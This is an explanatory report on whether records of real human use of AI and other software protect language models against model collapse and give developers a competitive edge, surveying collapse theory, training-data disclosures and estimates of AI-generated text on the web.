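# Human interaction data: its value as a defence against model collapse and as a competitive asset for AI developers

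## What human interaction data is, and why it might gain value

Human interaction data consists of records of people acting on a system, replying to it, or dealing with each other through it during real use. Examples include questions typed to a chatbot, clicks on search results, and replies to colleagues' emails. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use these records to train their models, but so far they have mainly used scraped web text, which is copied in bulk from public web pages, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

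That text now includes a good deal of writing by large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people publish it online and developers scrape it along with everything else. In 2023 a group of computer scientists found that models trained on other models' output lose information from one generation to the next. They named the effect model collapse and predicted that it would make records of genuine human use more valuable. Two claims have grown out of that prediction. The defence claim is that interaction data protects a developer's models against collapse, and the competitive claim is that it gives the developer a lasting advantage over rivals.

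### Three kinds of record

The records that AI developers now talk about most come from people using AI models. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on "interaction data" from individual users of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, unless they opted out. This data includes the prompts people send, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, the way they move between files, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating is explicit feedback because the user gives it on purpose, while a modified suggestion is implicit feedback, from which the AI developer has to infer the user's judgement.

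An interaction log is one stored record of such use. For chats, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) defines a single interaction as a triple (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, y is the model's reply and o is the user's next message. For example, if x is a request for a summary and y is a two-page summary, o might be "half that length, please". This message gives feedback on y even though nobody asked the user for a rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback in WildChat-1M, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Most of those conversations end before that point, since the average length is 2.54 turns.

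People using other software leave thinner records, which may contain only their choices and no prose. A search engine can log which result someone clicked and how soon they came back for another. A phone keyboard can log which of its corrections the owner undid. AI developers use this kind of data too. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* shows that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a short technical description of the model, lists data from users of Google's products and services separately from crawled, licensed and synthetic data.

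Interaction data also includes records of people dealing with each other through a platform, such as forum threads, comments and work email. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on the questions people put to its chatbot, Meta AI. The posts and comments are ordinary language that people write to each other, so they are closer to scraped web text than any other interaction data, and some of them are the same text.

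### Hard cases at the border

The European Union has had to make these distinctions in law. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has separate headings for public datasets, private and licensed datasets, data the provider scraped, user data, synthetic data, and everything else. Synthetic data is text or other content that a model generates specifically for training. Paid annotation, in which a developer pays people to label or write examples, belongs under the last of these headings.

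The template classifies data by how the developer obtained it, while interaction data is defined by what people were doing when they made the record. The two usually agree, but a public forum thread can be both interaction data and scraped web text. Two people discussing an engine fault on a forum are dealing with each other through a platform, so their thread is interaction data. If an AI company's crawler copies it, it falls under scraped data in the template, which lists forums and social media as examples. A Facebook comment thread falls under user data when Meta trains on it, because Meta runs the platform. The platform's owner may also hold private messages, deleted drafts, and records of who read what and for how long. A rival can scrape the public thread but not these other records, and that difference matters a good deal to the competitive claim.

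When a developer pays a contractor to chat with a model, the transcript has the same (x, y, o) form as any other chat. But the contractor has no use for the answers and continues for the pay, so this is paid annotation. The Commission likewise separates human labelling that a provider commissions from user data. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the chat collections that researchers use differ in recruitment, rewards and filtering. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) examines seven of them and trains "user models", which imitate the human side of a conversation, on different collections. A classifier could identify which collection a user model was trained on well above chance, even when the user models talked to the same assistant with the same aims. Filtering may explain part of this, so the result doesn't measure how payment affects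 people, but it does mean that a chat collection is poor evidence about users in general.

Interaction data can also come from people who are paid. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, says that the company may train on its employees' use of internal-only models, and GitHub has already trained on data from Microsoft employees. These employees are paid to do their jobs, and the record is a by-product of that work, so it counts as interaction data.

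GitHub makes an even finer distinction. It does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage, but it may train on the same code when Copilot processes it for a user who has not opted out. An unchanged file becomes interaction data once someone uses it with a model.

The ordinary chat log is the most awkward case. In the triple (x, y, o), a model wrote y, and x includes all of the model's earlier replies, so the model probably wrote more of the words in a typical log than the human did. The log is not synthetic data in the usual sense, because nobody generated it for training. But it still consists largely of generated text, so any defence it offers against model collapse has to come from the human part.

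### The stages of training, and what each one uses

Developers train a language model in stages, and interaction data does not play the same part in each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the model learns the statistical distribution of tokens this way from billions of sentences in books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the text is scraped from the web, and it is hard to match that scale with other sources. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text over all stages, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

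In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions with good answers. Professionals write some of these for pay (OpenAI mentions data representing "real-world knowledge work") and models generate others. A Copilot suggestion that a programmer accepted, or accepted and then corrected, can also serve as an example.

Reinforcement learning uses scores rather than examples. The model produces answers, which a test, a person or a second model scores, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's judgements of which answers are better. Interaction logs can supply both the prompts and the judgements. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data" from this stage among the text it trains on.

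Some uses of a log do not involve training. If an assistant looks up last week's conversation to answer today's question, the model does not change. The European Commission does not require providers to report such data unless the model actively learns from it.

The largest developers say they train on interaction data. The Commission's template has two questions about it, one on users' interactions with "the AI model" and one on interactions with the provider's other products. Anthropic, xAI (*Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, 2026) and Meta (2026, for its image model Muse Image) ticked "Yes" to both. OpenAI ticked "No" to the question about the model and "Yes" to the one about other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI probably read the first question as covering only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release, and counted chats with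 older models under ChatGPT. The template does not require the exact mix of training data, so how much interaction data the developers used, and at which stage, is not public. The AI Accountability Lab, which tracks these filings in *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 of them and complained of vagueness. It gave OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's filings a D+ each for usefulness.

The missing detail about training stages leaves a gap in the claim that interaction data defends against model collapse. Concern about a polluted web is mostly about pretraining, which uses the bulk of the text. Ratings, edits and follow-up messages are most obviously useful after pretraining. For example, user feedback that teaches a finished model to answer more briefly does not restore a rare dialect to its pretraining text.

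### Where the claim comes from

In 2023, the abstract of a preprint called *The Curse of Recursion* first predicted that data about "genuine human interactions with systems" would become increasingly valuable as LLM output spread through the web. A post about the preprint on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security researchers' blog, said this pollution of the web would favour firms that had already scraped it or that "control access to human interfaces at scale". *Nature* published the finished paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024, with the sentence in the abstract almost unchanged.

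The *Nature* paper describes the valuable data differently in its abstract, introduction and discussion. The abstract refers to data about interactions "with systems", which would include search clicks and keystrokes. The introduction refers to data about "human interactions with LLMs", such as chats. The discussion does not mention interactions. Instead, Shumailov and colleagues call for continued access to the original data source and to further data "not generated by LLMs". They warn that new models may become harder to train without web crawls from before the mass adoption of LLMs, or "direct access to data generated by humans at scale".

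The introduction and the discussion describe different assets. A library of scanned books would fit only the discussion's description, while the data of a start-up with a popular chatbot and no archive would fit only the introduction's. The discussion also uses the phrase "first mover advantage" to refer to access to data from before pollution by AI-generated content. People often read the phrase as a point about companies with many users, but a company could have this data without any users.

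Shumailov and colleagues also ran no experiments on interaction data. For language, they fine-tuned a small model called OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Their other experiments used handwritten digits and simple statistical distributions. They came closest to testing the remedy in a run that kept a random 10% of the original Wikipedia text in every round, and the model got only slightly worse. This result supports keeping human text in the training data, but they did not test whether chat logs or clicks would have the same effect.

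Two of the authors have since sounded calmer than much of the coverage. Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse is an important consideration but not an imminent disaster. Dhar reports in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that Shumailov thinks large companies check their data closely enough to notice trouble early and fix it, while people building models on a smaller scale are more exposed. If he is right, the developers with the most interaction data least need it as a defence against collapse.

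### The argument in five premises

Between "models collapse on generated text" and "interaction data will be valuable" there are several steps that the 2024 paper leaves out. Written in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Repeated training on generated text degrades models.
2. The web is filling with generated text, and developers cannot filter it out well enough.
3. Developers can improve models by training them on interaction logs.
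4. Interaction logs stay human enough to supply what generated text has lost.
5. Rivals cannot obtain the same logs, or replace them with something else.

The defence claim depends on premises 1 to 4, and the competitive claim only on premises 3 and 5. Both concern value to AI developers rather than to users or society. If a company can use a log to get programmers to accept more of its code suggestions, the log is worth money to the company whether or not the accepted code is any better, and the person whose work is in the log loses privacy.

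Either claim can be true while the other is false. If premises 1 to 4 hold but premise 5 fails, every developer needs fresh human records and can get them by running a chatbot, buying logs or using a shared collection such as WildChat-1M. Interaction data would then be necessary for every developer but would give none of them an advantage over competitors.

Interaction data could still give a developer a competitive advantage if good filtering prevented model collapse. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, in several languages, after it added interaction data from Microsoft employees to the training data. The company attributes the improvement to the new data coming from real development work, whereas its earlier models had learned from public code and hand-made samples. GitHub would have an advantage over competitors that could not get comparable records,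 even if the web contained no AI-generated material.

The defence claim has a further weakness even if all four of its premises are true, because interaction logs might be unnecessary if something cheaper also protects a model against collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy from later research, which is to keep a fraction of the earlier human-written data and add the generated data to it. A developer with a good archive could do that without recording any users. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about 2026, and Shumailov and colleagues asked for new human data as well as old.

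## How model collapse works, and how much human data prevents it

Premise 1, that repeated training on generated text degrades models, is clearly true when generated text replaces all earlier data, a regime researchers call replacement. The premise is much less certain under accumulation, in which developers keep the earlier data and add generated text to it. Much of the argument since 2023 has been about which regime is closer to real training and how much damage counts as collapse.

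### How errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare items in the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's output has lost most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) points out that average performance can look stable while rare patterns disappear, which makes the early stage easy to miss.

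They trace both stages to three sources of error. The main one is that every sample is finite. If an item makes up a share q of a distribution, a sample of M items misses it with probability (1−q)^M. This is about 37% for an item expected to appear once (q = 1/M) and about 5% for one expected to appear three times. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, it gives the missing item a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

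In this simplified setting, the process always ends with a single surviving item. Each item's chance of surviving equals its original share, so a spelling that appears in 1% of cases has a 99% chance of vanishing. Real language models also generalise from similar items and can produce phrases that weren't in their training data, which gives rare material some protection.

The second source of error is a model too limited to represent the data. For example, if the data has two humps and the model can produce only one, the fit will be wrong even with unlimited data. On its own, this error happens only once, because the second generation has to fit a single hump and can do so perfectly. The third source is imperfect training, where the learning procedure or its objective leads to a worse fit than the model could have achieved. All three kinds of error can compound, because each generation learns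 from data that contains the previous generation's errors.

A bell curve shows how quickly the errors can compound. Suppose each generation estimates the curve's mean and variance from 100 samples of the previous generation's curve. The variance estimate is unbiased, so the average variance over many runs stays the same. In a typical run, however, the variance shrinks, because the errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/99 a generation on average, so the variance typically halves in about 69 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1.

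With a million samples per generation, the same halving takes about 693,000 generations, so sampling error of this kind is no near-term threat to the broad shape of a model trained on trillions of tokens. The tail is more exposed, because even a huge dataset may contain only a few examples of something rare.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. People often introduce bias deliberately when they generate text by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. They do this because the result reads better, but the unlikely words they suppress are then missing from the next training set.

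### The Wikipedia experiment

Shumailov and colleagues measured the results of their Wikipedia experiment by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards.

To make the next training set, they cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned a new model on the continuations, used it to continue the original blocks again, and repeated this for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

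The paper reports that performance worsened by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when the later training sets contained no original text. This probably means that perplexity rose 20 to 28 points above the starting score of 34, since the accompanying chart runs up to 60. The generated text also got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

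Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the original model would never have generated. Part of the real tail of the distribution was therefore replaced by a false tail of accumulated errors. Repeated phrases were not the cause, since penalising repetition doubled perplexity compared with the original setup.

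The damage was much milder when the researchers kept 10% of the original text, and this result is the best-known evidence that a little human text can prevent much of the damage. But that version of the experiment also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

Two other details limit how far the experiment's results apply to large models. The researchers generated text by beam search, a method that looks for the likeliest continuations, so they discarded unlikely text by design as well as by chance. They also fine-tuned an existing model rather than pretraining one from scratch, which they ruled out because of the energy it would use.

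Every generation of the model continued human-written passages, and performance still fell when the training text was all generated. A chat log has a similar structure, with a human prompt and a generated reply, so human prompts evidently don't make the replies safe to train on.

### Replacement and accumulation

In the version of the Wikipedia experiment that kept no original text, the researchers discarded each generation's training data before training the next. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't do this. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and the larger sets presumably included both old and new text.

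They tested the difference by pretraining small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round they generated a new dataset as large as the original. In one condition they replaced the previous dataset with the new one, and in the other they added the new one to all the earlier data. They then trained another model from scratch. When they replaced the data, the error on held-out stories rose with every round, and faster at low temperature. When they accumulated it, the error stayed level or fell for every model size and temperature they tried.

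The accumulating models had more data, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, the researchers trained a third group of models only on generated stories, replacing the old set each time with a larger one that matched the size of the accumulated data. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories had a benefit beyond adding more text.

Linear regression shows why. In this setting a "model" is a straight-line rule with d adjustable numbers. Each generation fits the rule to T examples per round, and the fitted rule, plus random noise of variance σ², supplies the answers for the next round. The error after n rounds is:

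- under replacement, σ²d/(T−d−1) × n
- under accumulation, σ²d/(T−d−1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first expression grows without limit, while the sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times that of the first model under replacement, but only 1.55 times under accumulation. After 100 rounds, it is 100 times under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The terms in the sum shrink as 1/i² because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted rule 1/i as much as it would under replacement, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

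*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines the same workflow and extends the result from straight-line models to a much wider family of statistical models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, use it to extend their own regression results to that family. Ott proves that the regression and bell-curve results hold in almost every individual run, not only on average. In Ott's analysis, collapse happens unless the data grows fast enough or developers retain it.

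In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation replaces all earlier data but draws a larger sample. If the sample sizes are 100, 200, 300 and so on, the losses of variance still add up without limit, though very slowly. Doubling the sample each time, to 100, 200, 400 and so on, is fast enough that the variance typically falls by only about 2% in total, however many generations follow.

Accumulation worked less well with images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, and the error rose slowly even when they kept all the originals. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. This looks like early collapse, even though the run counts as a success for accumulation when judged by average error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of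 image model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly under accumulation.

So a bound on average error doesn't guarantee that the model preserves the tail of the distribution. Average error could stay within the π²/6 bound even as the model loses the rare languages or unusual medical cases that a developer cares about.

### When 1% counts as collapse

A few months later, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data in a training set can still lead to model collapse.

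Dohmatob and colleagues also used linear regression, but they trained a model once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples and studied how its error changes as the total number of examples grows. Normally the error has two parts, bias and variance, which a developer can reduce with more data. They found a third part, ζ, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so adding data can't bring the error below it. When data is plentiful, ζ is approximately p² × tr Δ, where p is the synthetic share and tr Δ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. Giving less weight to the synthetic examples doesn't remove this error unless the weighting in effect discards nearly all of them.

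The error floor is proportional to the square of p, the synthetic share of the data. If half the data is synthetic, the floor is a quarter of what it would be with synthetic data alone. At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is a ten-thousandth. "Collapse" here means that more data stops helping, and at 1% that may happen only when the error is too small for anyone to notice.

Synthetic data that clearly differs from real data generally does more harm to larger models. The theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, although greater size never removes the problem entirely. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 models trained on short stories and with small networks trained on handwritten digits support the theory.

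Their result is compatible with the one on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as data is added. In the accumulation formula, the error after ten rounds is only 1.55 times that of the first model, but the model has by then trained on ten times as much data. If all of that data had been original, the error would have fallen to a tenth of the first model's. The accumulating model's error is therefore about 15 times what it could have been, and this ratio grows with every round.

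Researchers have complained that the term "model collapse" is used loosely, and Schaeffer and colleagues devoted a 2025 paper to its varying definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already found that it was used for at least four phenomena: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and the amplification of earlier models' artefacts. A remedy for one may not work for another.

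This confusion also appears in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), which states that collapse is inevitable without real data and also that a small proportion of synthetic data can induce it. Both claims have support, but the first comes from work on distributions that shrink to a single outcome, and the second from work on error floors. A reader who combines them could easily conclude that 1% of generated text will destroy a model, which no one has shown.

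The milder sense of collapse may matter more for the value of human data. Even if a developer's model would never break down, the developer loses money if the next trillion tokens don't improve its performance. Original human text would then be worth more to that developer than the same amount of unchecked generated text.

### Checking generated data

Developers can often tell good synthetic examples from bad ones, though Dohmatob and colleagues assume they can't. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

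In one experiment, a model learned to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard linear algebra problem whose answers a computer can check. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it was right to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%. An outside checker could therefore find good answers to about three times as many problems as the model could by choosing among its own candidates.

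Feng and colleagues calculate how good the checker has to be for a simple task in which every example has one of two labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, training succeeds completely if p is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ) and fails completely if p is above it. This means that correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after the check. Without a checker, training fails once more than half the labels are wrong. A checker that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises that limit to 75%.

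The jump from complete success to complete failure comes from the unlimited data, and real results are more gradual. Imperfect checkers also helped in practice. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write news summaries and trained new models on them. The new models did worse than the model that wrote the summaries when there was no selection, but better when the summaries were suitably selected. A stronger model wasn't necessarily a better checker, since selection by the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than Llama 2's selection from its own summaries.

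A checker can only select from what the generator produces, so verification cannot restore lost parts of the tail, such as a rare dialect the model no longer writes in. When a question has many correct answers, variety can still shrink if the checker approves the common ones. Verification suits mathematics and programming better than it suits the full range of human language.

### How much human data is enough

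Theory gives no single percentage of human data that prevents collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that a simple statistical language model always collapses when its training data is entirely synthetic. When the training data also includes original data, the developer must limit how much synthetic data is added to keep the model close to the original distribution.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to find a threshold. In its setting, a developer keeps all earlier data and adds both generated and new human items at each step. The model's own output pulls it towards whatever it already favours, while the human data pulls it back towards the human distribution. The ratio of human to generated items, μ, determines how strongly the human data pulls. Marchi and colleagues derive a value of μ above which the model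 is sure to settle close to a stable point.

That value is enormous for anything like language, because it depends on the rarest item in the human data. Suppose the rarest item has a share of one in a thousand, the model generates at temperature 1, and training is perfect. The condition then requires more than two million human items for every generated one. Yet in this special case training on its own output doesn't move the model, and the equation takes it to the human distribution for any positive μ. The condition is sufficient for stability, but a model can be stable with far less human data than it requires. Marchi and colleagues show that an earlier threshold was too optimistic when there are many possible items, but a developer couldn't use the new one to decide how much text to buy.

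Suppose we apply the same equation to a question that people answer in two ways equally often, with a model that generates at temperature 0.5. This temperature squares the odds, so a 60–40 preference becomes roughly 69–31. To keep the two answers level, the developer needs at least one human item for every generated one. With one human item for every two generated ones, whichever answer gets ahead by chance ends up with about 79% of the total. At temperature 0.8, the developer needs only one human item for every four generated ones. The minimum amount of human data therefore depends heavily on how the text was generated, which a developer scraping the web usually can't know.

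### Models that train on each other's output

Most of this theory concerns a single model repeatedly trained on its own output. But a developer who scrapes the web also collects text generated by rivals' models.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They call a model collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A group of models is unstable, and its errors keep growing, if it has no link back to a stable source in the network, such as a supply of natural data or an old model that nobody updates.

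In one example, three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if human data makes up most of its training set, because a fixed share of an error that grows without limit also grows without limit. A high percentage of human data is therefore no guarantee against collapse, but this result requires endless rounds of training and a source entirely cut off from human data. A commercial model that its developer regularly retrains on some human text isn't cut off in this way. By the same theorem, a model trained purely on generated text doesn't collapse if that text comes only from models with stable sources of their own.

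Vu and colleagues tested a milder arrangement on real language models. They fine-tuned one copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and gave both some text from books. They then trained each copy over 15 generations on a mixture of its initial data and text generated by both copies. They measured loss, the error in predicting the right text.

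| Generated share of the training data | Mathematics model on mathematics | Science model on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 |
| Half | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 |
| All | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 |

The mathematics model got much worse at mathematics when all its training data was generated, but lost almost nothing when half was. With half generated data, the science model also became far better at mathematics, without ever seeing the mathematics model's human-written problems. Larger Llama models and groups of three models gave similar results. But the two models' answers also became more alike. On science questions, their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 (out of 1) with half generated data, whereas it fell slightly with none.

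The mathematics problems were private to one model, but the other still gained some of their benefit through published output. A developer with exclusive interaction data could likewise lose part of its competitive advantage if rivals train on its model's output.

### What the theory requires

Developers can avoid the worst forms of collapse by keeping original data in the mixture, checking generated data, or both. Neither method requires interaction logs.

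The mathematics doesn't require the original data to be human. Marchi and colleagues note that their "human data" can be anything drawn from a fixed outside distribution. In the accumulation experiment, the real data was TinyStories, a collection generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A data source stabilises training if the later models' errors can't affect it, and an archive of old web pages or scanned books meets that condition.

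Conversely, human data is not necessarily safe. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the data used to test the model. Logs from a narrow group of users, such as professional programmers, could therefore keep a general-purpose model's error from falling below a certain level, just as generated text does.

The checker can also be software rather than a user. A compiler can reject code that doesn't run, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. Users' choices could also filter answers, but only if they kept good answers more reliably than bad ones.

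All of these results assume a fixed target, but real language and real facts change, so the theorems don't establish how much new human data a developer needs to stay current. That data could come from interaction logs, new books, journalism or commissioned writing, and the theorems give no reason to prefer the logs.

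## Generated text on the web and its effect on models so far

Premise 2 is that the web is filling with generated text and that developers can't filter it out well enough. The first part is true, although estimates of the generated share in 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%, largely because researchers counted different things. The claim about filtering is doubtful for long English text and more plausible for other languages. As for premise 1, the damage seen in laboratories hasn't appeared in developers' published figures, but those figures measure only some of a model's abilities.

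### How much of the web is generated

New articles have one of the highest shares of AI-generated text on the web. According to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, 36% of new articles were mainly AI-generated a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new pages of all kinds from the Internet Archive and counted any that AI had written or helped to write.

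Two other groups sampled pages from whole Common Crawl snapshots of the web, which include old pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Visokay, Pan and colleagues took pages in all languages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They also corrected their estimates for mistakes by detectors, the programs that judge from patterns in a text whether a model wrote it.

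| Study | Pages sampled | Detectors and their errors | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; each wrongly flagged under 2% of human articles and missed under 2% of generated ones on average | 50% of new articles (early 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3; no errors on texts over 50 words in the researchers' own tests | 35% of new pages (mid-2025) |
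| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages | Open Pangram; flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT (July 2026) |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages | Open Pangram and, for English, Binoculars; each missed over a quarter of generated English text in a standard test | 24% of all pages; 33% of English-only pages (August 2026) |

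Graphite found a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025. Both findings can be right, because if half of all new pages are generated, the generated share of the whole web keeps rising towards half as new pages are added.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both groups used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for generated text that the detector misses, but the same adjustment would raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. They also removed menus and dropped pages with little text, which may explain more of the gap. Until someone reconciles the two results, the share of English pages with AI text could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

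*Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites the 74% figure from a study by the search-data company Ahrefs. It is the share of new pages that contain any AI-generated material. Most of the other figures also include text that AI only edited. If someone writes up a repair to an old tractor and asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar, the page may count as AI text, but the information about the tractor is still new and comes from a person.

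Even the highest of these figures is below an older forecast. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report's forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

### What search engines show and what developers keep

The share of AI-written pages on the web differs from the share that people see. Graphite's 2025 research found that people had written 86% of top Google results and 82% of the pages that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. Graphite suspects that the AI-written share of new articles stopped rising because publishers noticed how poorly those articles did in search.

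A later paper from the same firm, *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), is less reassuring. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about a thousand questions, and GPTZero classed 38.9% of those pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers write many pages to answer those. For more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%. The different mix of questions may explain much of the contrast with the 2025 result, but it can't explain the rise between January and June.

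For model collapse, the most important figure is the share of AI text left after a developer filters its crawl, but developers don't publish it. It is probably lower than the raw share if they favour prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by how many other well-connected domains link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most-connected group and 27.5% in the least-connected. The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 29.5% on .com. The two least-connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021.

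A developer could therefore avoid much of the generated text by dropping obscure sites, but this would also remove some of the rare material that the developer wanted to protect. The obscure sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a roofing contractor in France, and a model is unlikely to learn much about either trade from a site like the Financial Times.

### Ways to get human text without recording users

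The simplest alternative to interaction data is web text archived before late 2022. Common Crawl has published free snapshots since 2008, so no developer has a monopoly on this text, though early scrapers may have an advantage in pages that have since gone offline or that Common Crawl never reached. The archived text also seems to contain almost no generated text. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

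But older machine text may be harder to detect, though it is still a smaller problem for archives than their age. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 failed to detect the output of two early OpenAI models. Satharasi and Iyengar found that Wikipedia articles were growing more alike even before the public had language models. They suggested machine translation as a cause but didn't test this.

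A developer can filter newer text with a detector. Suppose it collects 1,000 new English articles, half of them generated. A detector that misclassifies 2% of each kind, a slightly higher error rate than Graphite measured for commercial detectors, would leave 490 human articles and 10 generated ones, so 2% of the result would be generated. Open Pangram, which anyone can download, missed 28% of generated English text in a standard test and flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. At those rates, it would leave about 478 human articles and 140 generated ones, or 23% generated. The best detectors are priced by the word, and cost was one reason Visokay and colleagues didn't run Pangram 4 on their full sample.

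Graphite tested its detectors on articles that a model wrote from start to finish. It didn't test them on model drafts that a person had rewritten, which may be harder to detect.

Detectors do much worse outside English. On a multilingual test, Open Pangram detected only 36% of generated text and Pangram 4 detected 71%. Open Pangram also flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, though a model could have written almost none of them. A developer who filtered with it would throw away more than a quarter of the human text on such pages.

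Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork. The company that runs a model can adjust its word choices to form a hidden statistical pattern, which a matching program can later detect. But a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it may come from a model that doesn't add one, and Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to get around. They suggest instead attaching cryptographic provenance records to documents to certify that a person wrote them. For web text this is still mostly a proposal, and most pages have no such records, so developers can't rely on them to build a training set.

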